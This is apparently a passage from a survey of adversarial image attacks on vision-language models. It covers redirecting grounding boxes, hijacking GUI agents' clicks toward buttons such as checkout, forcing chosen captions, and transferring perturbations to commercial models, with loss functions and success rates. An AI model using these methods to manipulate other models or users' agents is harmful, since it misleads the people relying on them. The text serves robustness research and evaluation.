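For the exclusive target, Gao and colleagues chose a box in the top left corner that covers 4% of the image. The model's box matched it with an IoU above 0.5 in 61.84% of cases, compared with 0.13% for clean photographs. The attack with the permuted target succeeded in 30.14% of cases, but clean photographs already produced a match in 8.89%, so the attack added about 21 percentage points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the permuted attack is harder because its target boxes vary in position and are more precise, while the corner box is fixed and larger. Backdoor attacks can redirect the box in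 a similar way, but the attacker tampers with the model beforehand. In an example from *IAG* (2025), the user asks for "the black shoe" and the compromised model boxes the white one.

Gao and colleagues suggest that attacking the features worked better than attacking the answer because the embedding attack disrupts the visual information that grounding depends on. In their view, the box-text attack mainly affects text generation, which may matter less for a visual task. This explanation isn't very convincing. Both attacks change only pixels, and the box-text attack also has to work through the image features, since the language model receives nothing else from the photograph. MiniGPT-v2 also produces the box by generating text.

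A likelier reason is that the box-text loss measures the box's error poorly, because it treats every token alike. Suppose coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 and the man's box is 100 units wide. Changing the last digit of his left edge from 2 to 9 moves that edge by only seven units, so the box still easily passes the IoU test. PGD can therefore raise the loss greatly by making correct last digits improbable, without causing any errors. The embedding attack doesn't have this problem. If this explanation is right, an attack on the output should outperform the embedding attack once its loss accounts for each digit's place value. Research on computer screens has since tested that idea.

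### Clicking the wrong button

Software agents that operate a computer for a user rely on a form of grounding. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "proceed to checkout", and outputs the coordinates to click. The click is correct if it lands inside the right button or field. If the model outputs a box instead, the click goes to its center. This test is even looser than IoU, because a box of the right size can be off by up to half its width and still pass.

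Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, applied Gao and colleagues' approach to three GUI grounding models, again with 16/255 and 100 steps. They tested the models on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 tasks on phone, desktop and web screens. At high resolution, the feature attack succeeded on 59.00% of the tasks OS-Atlas had solved and 41.32% of those UGround had solved.

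Zhao and colleagues also tried to force the click into a fixed region in the top left corner covering 0.04% of the screen. This worked in 0.43% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.85% on UGround. With images of about 200,000 pixels, the figures rose to 3.66% and 23.30%. SeeClick, an older model that takes only images of this size, clicked in the corner 76.33% of the time. The OS-Atlas and UGround figures are much lower than Gao and colleagues' 61.84%, but the target region was also a hundred times smaller relative to the image.

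*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) has the strongest results so far. It defines a separate loss for each of the attacker's two possible goals. Both losses start from p(v), the probability that the model assigns to each value v from 0 to 9 at a given digit position.

The untargeted version computes the average digit at each position, Σ v · p(v), multiplies it by its place value (100, 10 or 1), and adds the results to get an expected coordinate. The two coordinates give an expected click, and PGD maximizes the squared distance between this click and the center of the correct element. Changing a hundreds digit by one moves the click 100 units, so the gradient concentrates on the digits that affect the click's position most.

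This loss suits a targeted attack less well, because an average can be right when the answer is wrong. Suppose the attacker wants a 5 in the hundreds place. If the model gives 1 a probability of 48%, 8 a probability of 16% and 9 a probability of 36%, the average is exactly 5, but the model writes 1. The targeted version therefore raises the probability of each target digit directly:

L = −Σ a · log p(target digit) / Σ a

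The sums run over all digit positions, and a is the place value. For a three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit gets 100/111 of the weight, or about 90%. PGD minimizes L.

Ran and Zhao compared these losses with simpler ones on OS-Atlas and UGround, using a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 100 steps throughout. Each figure is the attack's success rate on tasks the model solved correctly without it.

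| What the loss measures | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between image features | 58.45% | 42.21% | – | – |
| Probability of all answer tokens | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Probability of the digits, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Probability of the digits, weighted by place | 62.65% | 53.87% | 44.86% | 62.67% |
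| Distance of the expected click | 75.07% | 72.93% | 15.73% | 27.59% |

In the first two rows, the feature attack does much better than the plain attack on the answer, which reproduces Gao and colleagues' finding on other models. The feature attack's results are also within one point of Zhao and colleagues'. Place weights reverse this order. On UGround, they alone raise the success of the untargeted digit attack from 26.98% to 53.87%, above that of the feature attack. The expected-click loss does better still. This is good evidence that the box-text attack was weakened by a badly chosen loss, and that attacking features has no general advantage. But the evidence comes from screenshots and different models, so Gao and colleagues' comparison is worth repeating on photographs with a place-weighted loss.

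The targeted results are more worrying for a user. Each target was another element on the same screen, chosen at random, and the median target covered 0.8% of the screen. In one of Ran and Zhao's examples, UGround should click the quantity field on a shopping page but clicks the checkout button instead. The attacks also remain effective with smaller budgets. With a budget of 4/255 and a sample of 300 tasks per setting, untargeted attacks succeeded about 54% of the time on both models, while targeted attacks succeeded 24.91% of the time on OS-Atlas and 34.67% on UGround.

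All these figures are for an attacker who has the model's weights and a screenshot that reaches the model unchanged. Fixed JPEG compression or blurring cut the untargeted success rate to between 13.09% and 20.92%, and the targeted rate to below 5%, but also lowered normal accuracy by up to five points. Ran and Zhao didn't account for these defenses when optimizing the attack, and an attacker who included the compression in the optimization would probably do better.

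The attacks also transfer weakly between OS-Atlas and UGround, even though both models build on Qwen2-VL. The untargeted attack succeeded on 17.01% of tasks when screenshots altered to fool OS-Atlas were given to UGround, and on 38.56% in the other direction. The feature attack succeeded on 14.16% and 54.72%, respectively, so it can still be useful when the attacker doesn't know the target model. It also needs no instruction, so one altered screenshot can be used whatever the user asks.

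### Changing the expression

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, replacing one word lowered ALBEF's validation accuracy from 58.44% to 49.17%. As in retrieval, some of the answers counted as errors may be correct for the changed description. If "the man in the red hat" becomes "the man in the red seat", the man on the bench may be the better answer.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, tried to avoid this problem by removing information that the phrase doesn't need. "The man in the red hat throwing a ball" contains two properties, and in the park photograph either one is enough to identify him. "The man" alone isn't, because there is another man on the bench. Their method, PEELING, needs no access to the model's weights and works as follows:

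1. ChatGPT splits the expression into an object and its properties, with ten worked examples in the prompt.
2. The program builds shorter expressions from the object alone or the object with some of its properties.
3. OFA, in a version that answers questions about images, checks each candidate with three questions: how many such objects there are, whether there is more than one, and whether any of them is a reflection. The program keeps an expression only if all three answers are acceptable.
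4. The program rewords the expression by translating it into German and back, replaces a word with a synonym and adds a typing error.

Chang and colleagues tested the version of OFA fine-tuned for grounding. Its accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original RefCOCO test expressions to 68.0% on PEELING's, from 84.4% to 64.0% on RefCOCO+, and from 86.5% to 72.7% on RefCOCOg. The average relative loss was 21.4%, compared with 11.2% for an existing method that only substitutes words.

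Some of that loss comes from expressions that no longer identify the right object. Three people checked samples of PEELING's expressions and found that 90.0% of those from RefCOCO still identified the right object, as did 93.3% from RefCOCO+ and 96.0% from RefCOCOg. Even if the model failed on every invalid RefCOCO expression, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 75.6%, still about 14 points below the original figure.

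The comparison is also not quite equal, because the original accuracy covers the whole test set, while PEELING works only on expressions with more properties than they need, which made up 46.2% of a manually checked sample. Removing properties also does less harm than the method's last step. Chang and colleagues attribute an average loss of 11.1% to removing properties and 14.2% to the rewording and typing errors in the last step.

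Newer models seem to cope better with shorter expressions. Dong and colleagues deleted one random descriptor from each expression, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost only 4.7 points on RefCOCO, 5.3 on RefCOCO+ and 4.6 on RefCOCOg. Their test was harsher than PEELING in one way, because it did not ensure that the shortened expression still identified a single object. But it did not include typing errors or synonyms.

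### Hard test sets that are also called adversarial

Some benchmarks are called adversarial although nobody has attacked their images. Dong and colleagues' Ref-Adv, for example, pairs ordinary photographs with difficult expressions. Each photograph contains at least three objects of the same kind, including a "hard distractor" that fits part of the description. GPT-4o wrote most of the expressions, and people wrote the rest. GPT-4o picked out the two most similar objects and gave just enough detail to tell them apart, often using a negation such as "not wearing a tie". Three annotators then had to agree that each expression was correct and unambiguous, and only 18.7% of those GPT-4o wrote passed.

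Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets 92.7% of expressions right on RefCOCO and 58.3% on Ref-Adv. That 34-point drop is larger than the one FGA causes in ALBEF, but it involves no perturbation. An attack result compares the same photograph and phrase before and after a change that should make no difference, whereas Ref-Adv uses harder expressions, which a model can get better at by reasoning better. Sato and colleagues list 68.0% for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on the public part of Ref-Adv. Neither Ref-Adv score shows whether a perturbation of 2/255 would make the model box the wrong man.

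An older dataset is also called Ref-Adv. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) built it for *Words aren't enough, their order matters* by asking people to rewrite RefCOCOg expressions, using mostly the same words, so that they referred to a different object. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". ViLBERT, then the best model, scored 83.63% on the standard test set and 70.90% on the rewritten expressions, while people scored 96% on a sample of the rewritten ones. This test is the reverse of an adversarial attack, because the correct answer changes and a model fails by keeping its old one.

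*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests grounding on computer screens by varying the appearance of web pages and the wording of instructions while keeping the target element the same. For example, an instruction may name a button directly or describe it by its position next to another element. Like an attack, these changes preserve the correct answer, but no optimizer searches for the most damaging version. The score therefore measures how well a model handles ordinary variation, and an attacker with access to gradients could probably push it much lower.

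## How attacks change a generated caption

Whether an attack on visual grounding succeeds depends on where the model places its one box. A caption is a sequence of words, each dependent on the ones before it, so an attack can change one detail, the whole description, or only the wording.

### One word at a time

At each step, a captioning model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The model converts them into probabilities and adds one word to the sentence. The probability of a whole caption S = (S₁, …, S_N) for a photograph x is therefore a product:

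p(S | x) = Πₜ p(Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁, x)

The simplest way to produce a caption is greedy decoding, which adds the most probable word each time. Suppose the caption for the park photograph so far is "A man throws a", and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "ball" and 25% to "frisbee". If a perturbation reverses that order, the caption names the wrong object but can still end correctly with "to a dog". Changing the second word does more damage because it also changes some of the later words, without the attacker having to target them. After "A kitchen", the words "throws a ball" are very unlikely whatever the photograph shows, and the model will probably continue with a stove or a sink.

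To force an exact caption under greedy decoding, the attacker has to make each target word the model's most probable next word. The sentence as a whole doesn't need a high probability. If each of ten words has a probability of 90%, the sentence has a probability of only about 35%, but greedy decoding still outputs it.

### Three aims

An attacker may want any wrong caption, one exact sentence, or a caption that contains chosen words. To get any wrong caption, the attack maximizes −log p(S | x′), where S is a correct caption and x′ is the altered photograph. To get an exact sentence S*, it minimizes −log p(S* | x′). Getting chosen words into the caption requires a different loss, because they may appear anywhere in it.

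Success is harder to define when an attack only has to make a caption wrong than when it has to produce an exact sentence. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful if the text differs from the model's answer for the clean image, and a targeted attack as successful only if the text matches the target exactly. Under the untargeted rule, changing "A man throws a ball to a dog" to "A man tosses a ball to his dog" is a success, although both captions are true. The targeted rule counts an attack as a failure even if only one article in the sentence is wrong.

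Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, thought that counting untargeted successes made no sense. When they only lowered the probability of the original caption, the model produced ungrammatical strings, though they showed just two examples. They reasoned that every meaningful caption is surrounded by a huge number of meaningless ones, so an attack that only moves away from the original tends to produce one of those.

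### Show-and-Fool

Most later work starts from Show-and-Fool, an attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues built for the second and third aims and described in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017). "Grounding" in the title broadly means connecting language with images, and the attack concerns only captioning. It targeted Show-and-Tell, an early captioning model in which a convolutional network turns the photograph into features and a recurrent network writes the caption from them.

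Show-and-Fool has no fixed perturbation budget. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖, the L2 distortion, is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. A larger c makes success more likely and the perturbation more visible. The attack starts with c = 1, multiplies it by ten until it succeeds, and then searches for a smaller value that still works. Each run takes 1,000 steps, or about 38 seconds.

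For an exact sentence, the loss compares logits:

loss = Σₜ max( −κ, max zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) )

The inner maximum runs over all words k except the target word Sₜ, zₜ(k) is the logit of word k at position t, and κ is a safety margin, usually 1. Suppose the target word at some position is "bear", with a logit of 5, and the highest-scoring other word is "sign", with 7. The term is then 2, and the optimizer tries to reduce it. If "bear" rises to 8.5 while "sign" stays at 7, the difference is −1.5, so the term stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. Further optimization can then focus on target words that don't yet rank first. Despite this apparent advantage, Chen and colleagues got similar results by minimizing −log p(S* | x′) instead.

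They took their target sentences from captions that Show-and-Tell had generated for other MSCOCO photographs, because the model can only write the kinds of sentence it has learned. On 1,000 photographs, with a word-for-word match required for exact sentences, they got these results:

| Target | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 95.8% | 2.213 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 |
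| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 |

The distortion is measured on pixel values between −1 and 1. Spread evenly over an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for this encoder, a distortion of 2.213 changes each pixel value by about half a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, a photograph of a stop sign got the caption "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

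Most of the 4.2% that failed came close to their targets. Chen and colleagues compared the failed captions with their targets using two measures of word overlap, and at c = 10 the captions scored 0.415 on BLEU-4 and 0.407 on METEOR. When Show-and-Tell and a second model, Show-Attend-and-Tell, described the same clean photographs, their captions agreed less, scoring 0.352 and 0.300. The comparison is rough, because the scores for the failed attacks cover the five best captions for each image. Still, many of the failures probably conveyed the false message in slightly different words.

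The keyword version applies the same margin to each keyword at the position where it scores best. Without a target sentence to supply the preceding words, the attack uses the model's current caption, which it refreshes every five steps. Two keywords may score highly at the same position, such as "dog" and "cat" as the second word. As soon as one ranks first there, the loss excludes the other from that position. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the attack changed the caption for a photograph of a cake to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

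Forcing three keywords into a caption took more image distortion than forcing a complete sentence, even though keywords leave the model more freedom. This is likely because the model could already write the complete sentence, whereas with keywords the optimizer also has to find a sentence that contains them and that the model can write.

### Whether captions are harder to attack than labels

Chen and colleagues argued that captioning is strictly harder to attack than image classification. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, whereas a captioning model can produce an almost infinite number of captions, many of which mean the same thing. The attack also has to work through both a convolutional network and a recurrent one.

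To support this, they attacked only the image classifier on which Show-and-Tell's encoder is based. Two standard attacks made the classifier output the chosen wrong label every time. They then gave the altered images to Show-and-Tell and counted an attack as successful if the caption contained the wrong label or a broader term for it, such as "vegetable" or "food" for broccoli. Even by this generous standard, one attack succeeded in only 34.5% of cases and the other in 22.4%.

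A wrong label doesn't reliably produce a wrong caption. Captions can still be changed, and Show-and-Fool did so 95.8% of the time with less distortion than either classifier attack. The classifier attacks' low rates may also arise simply because the recurrent network takes the encoder's internal features as input, not the label, and because training on captions may have changed the encoder's weights.

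The attack was difficult to transfer to another captioning model. Chen and colleagues built adversarial images using Show-and-Tell, gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell, and compared the resulting captions with the target captions. At a mean distortion of 3.268, the BLEU-4 score was 0.109. Setting the margin κ to 10 and c to 1,000 raised the score to 0.245, but it also raised the distortion to 21.778, or roughly five brightness levels per pixel value. That is about ten times the distortion of the original attack. Chen and colleagues call these examples highly transferable because 0.245 is not far from 0.352, the score for agreement between the two models on clean images.

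### Leaving some words open

Xu and colleagues wanted to fix some words at chosen positions and leave the others to the model, as in "A ___ dog ___ on a bed". The probability of such a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all complete captions that fit it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three gaps allow a trillion combinations, so the sum is too long to compute. Xu and colleagues tried two ways around this:

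- Generalized expectation maximization (GEM) alternates between estimating which words are likely in the gaps and changing the image to suit them. It considers only the three likeliest words per gap, which leaves 27 combinations for three gaps.
- Structural support vector machines with latent variables fill each gap with the single best word. They then increase the margin between the resulting sentence and its strongest competitor.

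The table gives success rates for 5,000 target captions on 1,000 photographs.

| Gaps | GEM, Show-Attend-and-Tell | Support vector machines, Show-Attend-and-Tell | GEM, Show-and-Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.26% | 98.06% | 44.04% |
| One | 91.54% | 91.26% | 50.34% |
| Two | 75.90% | 84.66% | 40.94% |
| Three | 56.04% | 75.26% | 34.08% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline on Show-Attend-and-Tell to the uncertainty that gaps create for the words after them. But a caption with gaps can't really be a harder target, because the gaps come from a complete caption, and an attacker who restores the missing words can use the attack that succeeds 99.26% of the time. The lower figures therefore mainly measure how well the two optimizers cope with gaps, rather than how well the model resists attack.

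The figures for Show-and-Tell are low for a different reason. This model passes the image features to its recurrent network only once, before the first word, so the gradient for a late word has to travel back through all the earlier steps to reach the image. Show-Attend-and-Tell, by contrast, uses the image features at every word. Consistent with this explanation, attack success on Show-and-Tell fell from the beginning of the caption to the end.

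Success rates also vary within a single architecture. On another trained copy of Show-and-Tell, Show-and-Fool's success rate for complete captions was 65.86%, far below the original 95.8%, while GEM's was 71.34%. Much of the drop is probably because Xu and colleagues ran both attacks with one fixed trade-off between success and distortion, whereas Chen and colleagues had searched for a suitable c for each image. When Xu and colleagues penalized distortion ten times as heavily in a test on Show-Attend-and-Tell, GEM's success rate fell from 94.02% to 41.26%.

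### Attacking only the image encoder

Show-and-Fool and GEM both need the weights of the network that generates the caption. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that does not. It takes a target photograph that already has the desired caption and changes the original photograph until an internal layer φ of the encoder responds to both in nearly the same way, by minimizing ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_target)‖². If the features matched perfectly, the rest of the model would receive the same input for both photographs and generate the same caption.

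On Show-and-Tell, the generated caption exactly matched the target photograph's caption in 31.9% of cases with the smallest of four perturbation sizes and 64.1% with the largest. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, the figures were 39.3% and 66.7%. The two models differ far less under this attack than in Xu and colleagues' tests. This fits the gradient-based explanation, since the attack sends no gradients through the recurrent network.

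The result also helps explain why Chen and colleagues' classifier attacks failed. Both approaches target only the encoder, but changing the label rarely changed the caption, while changing the internal features often reproduced a whole sentence word for word. Aafaq and colleagues used larger perturbations than Show-and-Fool, with a mean distortion of 6.555 for the 64.1% result.

They considered an exact match too strict, so they also counted an attack as successful if the caption's METEOR score against the target exceeded a threshold. With the lowest threshold, 0.15, the success rate for the smallest perturbation on Show-and-Tell rose from 31.9% to 71.3% on the same images and captions.

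### A network that produces the perturbation

All the attacks that optimize each photograph separately are slow. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation for it in half a second. Show-and-Fool took 44 seconds in their tests. The generator's aim is any wrong caption, within a budget of 16/255, and its training combines three losses:

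1. The encoder's features for the altered photograph should differ from those for the original.
2. The altered photograph should no longer match its true caption in a shared space of images and texts, both as a whole and region by region.
3. The new caption should differ from the true one.

The second loss pushes a photograph away from its caption in a matching space, which amounts to an attack on image-text retrieval. Wu and colleagues' comparison of the losses therefore helps show how much captioning and retrieval have in common. They scored captions with CIDEr, multiplied here by 100 as in most papers. On Flickr30K, Show-Attend-and-Tell scored 47.2 without an attack. Training the generator with only the feature loss lowered this to 35.0, with only the retrieval-style loss to 27.3, and with only the caption loss to 26.8, so the retrieval-style loss did almost as much harm as attacking the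 caption itself. All three losses together lowered the score to 22.4.

The generator learned from a copy of Show-Attend-and-Tell that had been trained on the small Flickr8k dataset. Against a copy trained on MSCOCO, it lowered CIDEr from 102.1 to 53.5. Against a captioning model with a different architecture, it lowered CIDEr from 117.2 to 73.5. Show-and-Fool lowered it to 88.7, and random noise of the same maximum size lowered it to 115.5. However, these results used a generous perturbation limit of 16/255. On MSCOCO, halving the limit left CIDEr at 92.5, which removed most of the damage.

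Forty people judged six of the wrong captions, and 220 of the 240 judgments were that the sentence was grammatical and clear. Most of the objections were to the caption about a group of birds sitting on a bed. Untargeted attacks therefore don't necessarily produce ungrammatical strings like those Xu and colleagues found, although both studies looked at very few captions.

### Attacks without gradients

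An attacker who can only submit images and read the captions has no gradients to follow. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, handle this case by trial and error:

1. A captioning network with an attention mechanism gives each pixel a weight for each word it writes. The attack adds up these weights over the caption and keeps the half of the image with the highest totals.
2. It creates a set of candidate images, each with different pixels in that region changed by up to 50 brightness levels.
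3. It forms new candidates by adding half the difference between two existing ones to a third, a method called differential evolution.
4. It asks the target model for captions and keeps the candidates with the lowest BLEU scores. Five rounds are enough.

Changing 500 pixels lowered Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU-4 score on MSCOCO from 0.250 to 0.119. Changing 1,000 pixels lowered the score of BLIP, the newer model, from 0.266 to 0.200.

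The attention step, which gives the attack its name, seems to contribute very little. When Li and colleagues picked the pixels at random, BLEU-4 on MSCOCO still fell by 0.130 and 0.062. They also report that differential evolution outperformed PGD, which lowered BLEU-4 by 0.093 on Show-Attend-and-Tell. But they limited PGD to changes of eight levels, so the comparison doesn't show that attacks work better without gradients. The size of the attack's effect is also uncertain, because in a later experiment on retraining it lowered Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU-1 by 59 points out of 100, compared with 12.7 in the main results.

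### Multimodal large language models with known weights

The same objectives apply to multimodal large language models, with the user's prompt added to the context. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. The researchers had full access to the model's weights.

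The untargeted attack used 100 steps of a PGD variant to make one correct caption less probable. On 500 MSCOCO photographs, CIDEr fell from 121.30 to 12.86 at 4/255 and to 6.34 at 8/255. A stronger version, which uses several correct captions and attacks the most resistant photographs again at higher numerical precision, reduced CIDEr to 1.63 at 8/255. An attack that pushes a model away from only one of many correct captions can make the model look more robust than it is.

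In the targeted attack, Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output three chosen captions for each of 25 photographs. The success rate approached 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255. The test was small, and each attack took 10,000 steps, ten times as many as a Show-and-Fool run, but there is no sign that a much larger language model makes a caption harder to impose when the image encoder is an ordinary CLIP. Some encoders trained to withstand attacks gave partial protection at 4/255, but most of the targeted attacks succeeded at 8/255. The versions of LLaVA that Malik and colleagues built on an encoder hardened during large-scale pretraining resisted the attacks much better.

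### Commercial models

The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, so attackers build the image on open encoders and hope that it transfers. The usual method resembles Aafaq and colleagues' attack, but with several encoders at once. Given encoders E₁ to E_M, it maximizes

(1/M) Σᵢ sim( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_target) )

where sim is a similarity such as the cosine. The attacker no longer asks for an exact sentence. The aim is a description of whatever the target photograph shows.

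*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses five open encoders, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, eight times the usual budget in retrieval tests. Besides matching the images as a whole, the attack groups patch features into ten clusters and matches these clusters between the two images, less strictly where a cluster has no good counterpart. At every step, it tests the altered image at five brightness levels and with random color shifts, so that the perturbation depends less on how a company processes uploaded images.

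With the prompt "Describe this image", the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of 1,000 image pairs across three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Luna and Terra), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In examples of successful attacks from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

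Newer models are not clearly harder to fool. PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded on 69.20% of images with Claude 4.6 and 76.50% with Claude 4.7. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues improved it in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026). Like Wu and colleagues, they trained a generator, but they use its output to start an ordinary gradient attack, in place of the usual random noise. On six open models, 50 steps from the learned start succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random start. On GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the learned start added 4.4 percentage points to the strongest version of PRAF-Attack.

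All these rates depend on how similar the description has to be to count as a success. In Shahgir and colleagues' tests, the attacked model writes short captions for the altered photograph and the target photograph, and a similarity score for the two captions decides the outcome. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a very strict threshold of 0.9:

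| Model | Success rate at 0.9 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 3.3% | 0.416 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 0.613 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 15.0% | 0.614 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 0.456 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 4.6% | 0.456 |

Average similarities are between 0.41 and 0.61, so a lower threshold would count many of these failures as successes. At the strict threshold of 0.9, the attacker rarely gets a description equivalent to that of the target photograph. Even when an attack fails, the model may have described the original photograph incorrectly, because a caption that mixes the two photographs or fits neither also scores below 0.9.

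The thinking modes, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, did not consistently protect against the attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a case with o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of an image. The model flagged the center of an altered image as uncertain, called it "glitchy" and inspected it more closely, but its final description was still close to the attacker's target.

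## What BLEU, CIDEr and related scores record when a caption is attacked

When an attack lowers BLIP's CIDEr score from 133 to 105, the model's captions have become less like the ones people wrote for the same photographs. The score doesn't show how many captions are now false, or whether the errors are serious. The other common caption scores share this limitation, and a given wrong word affects each of them differently.

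### Five ways to compare a caption with its references

All five scores use the human reference captions, not the photograph. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for the first four as the MSCOCO evaluation server computes them.

BLEU-4, originally a score for machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and

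BLEU-4 = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b penalizes short captions. It equals 1 if the caption is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the caption's length and r is the reference's. Repeating a word doesn't help, because each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in a single reference.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the caption and a reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its score combines the fraction of the reference and the fraction of the caption that this sequence covers. METEOR matches words one to one and also accepts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word. It lowers the score if the matched words are scattered over many separate runs.

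CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed for captions, gives more weight to rare n-grams. The weight of an n-gram w in a sentence is

g(w) = (share of the sentence's n-grams that are w) · log(number of images / number of images with w in a reference)

A word that occurs in the references of every image, as "a" nearly does, has a weight of zero. For each n from 1 to 4, the weights of all n-grams in a sentence form a vector gⁿ. CIDEr averages the cosine between the caption c and each of the m references sⱼ:

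CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ gⁿ(c) · gⁿ(sⱼ) / (‖gⁿ(c)‖ ‖gⁿ(sⱼ)‖)

The final score is the mean of the scores for the four values of n. The MSCOCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, that limits repeated n-grams, penalizes differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Most papers multiply by another 100, so the maximum is 1,000 and a score of 133 is possible.

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) uses a parser to turn each caption into a scene graph, a list of statements about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It then compares the caption's statements with those in the references. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the caption's statements that the references contain and R is the share of the references' statements that the caption contains. A statement gets credit only if all its elements match. Two words match if they are forms of the same word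 or belong to the same set of synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database.

### One wrong word

Suppose the only reference for the park photograph is "A man plays with a brown dog in the park", and the attacked model writes the same sentence with "bear" in place of "dog". Nine of the ten words still match, as do seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and three of the seven four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so b is 1 and

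BLEU-4 = (9/10 · 7/9 · 5/8 · 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

If the model writes "puppy" instead of "bear", the result is also 0.66, although a puppy is a dog and the caption may still be true.

For CIDEr, suppose there are 5,000 images. "Dog" and "kitchen" each appear in the reference captions of 250 images, "bear" in those of 100, "puppy" in 25, "brown" and "black" in 500 each, and "park" in 125. Suppose also that the squared weights of all the words in the reference, without the common factor for sentence length, add up to 42. For SPICE, suppose the parser finds six statements: there is a man, there is a dog, there is a park, the dog is brown, the man plays with the dog, and the man is in the park.

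| Change | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr, single words only | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" to "puppy" | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| "dog" to "bear" | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "brown" to "black" | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| "park" to "kitchen" | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

CIDEr is lower for "puppy" than for "bear", though it should be higher. Neither word matches the reference, so neither adds to the numerator. But each adds its weight to the caption's vector in the denominator, and "puppy" has more weight because it is rarer. Full CIDEr would be lower in every row because it also includes longer n-grams.

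SPICE also gives the two animals the same score, because WordNet lists "puppy" as a kind of dog, not a synonym, so both words remove the same three statements. Replacing "bicycle" with "bike" would not lower the score, since those words are synonyms. SPICE gives a wrong animal and a wrong color different scores, whereas BLEU-4 is 0.66 for both. BLEU-4 is highest for the last row, where the whole scene has moved indoors, because the changed word is at the end of the caption and appears in fewer n-grams than a word in the middle.

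With five references, the results are less extreme because one reference may well contain "puppy". The MSCOCO server also adds up BLEU's n-gram counts over all captions before it calculates the score. Chen, Fang and colleagues warn that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences, where long matches are rare.

### Unequal drops for the same captions

Yu and colleagues report a complete set of scores for one captioning model on MSCOCO under DeBias-Attack, which they built for retrieval. The last column shows how much Shen and colleagues' RAO lowered BLIP's scores with a quarter of the perturbation budget.

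| Score | No attack | DeBias-Attack, 8/255 | Relative drop | Relative drop under RAO, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 39.7 | 18.1 | 54% | 22% |
| METEOR | 31.0 | 18.7 | 40% | 14% |
| ROUGE-L | 60.0 | 42.8 | 29% | 10% |
| CIDEr | 133.3 | 56.3 | 58% | 21% |
| SPICE | 23.8 | 11.9 | 50% | 17% |

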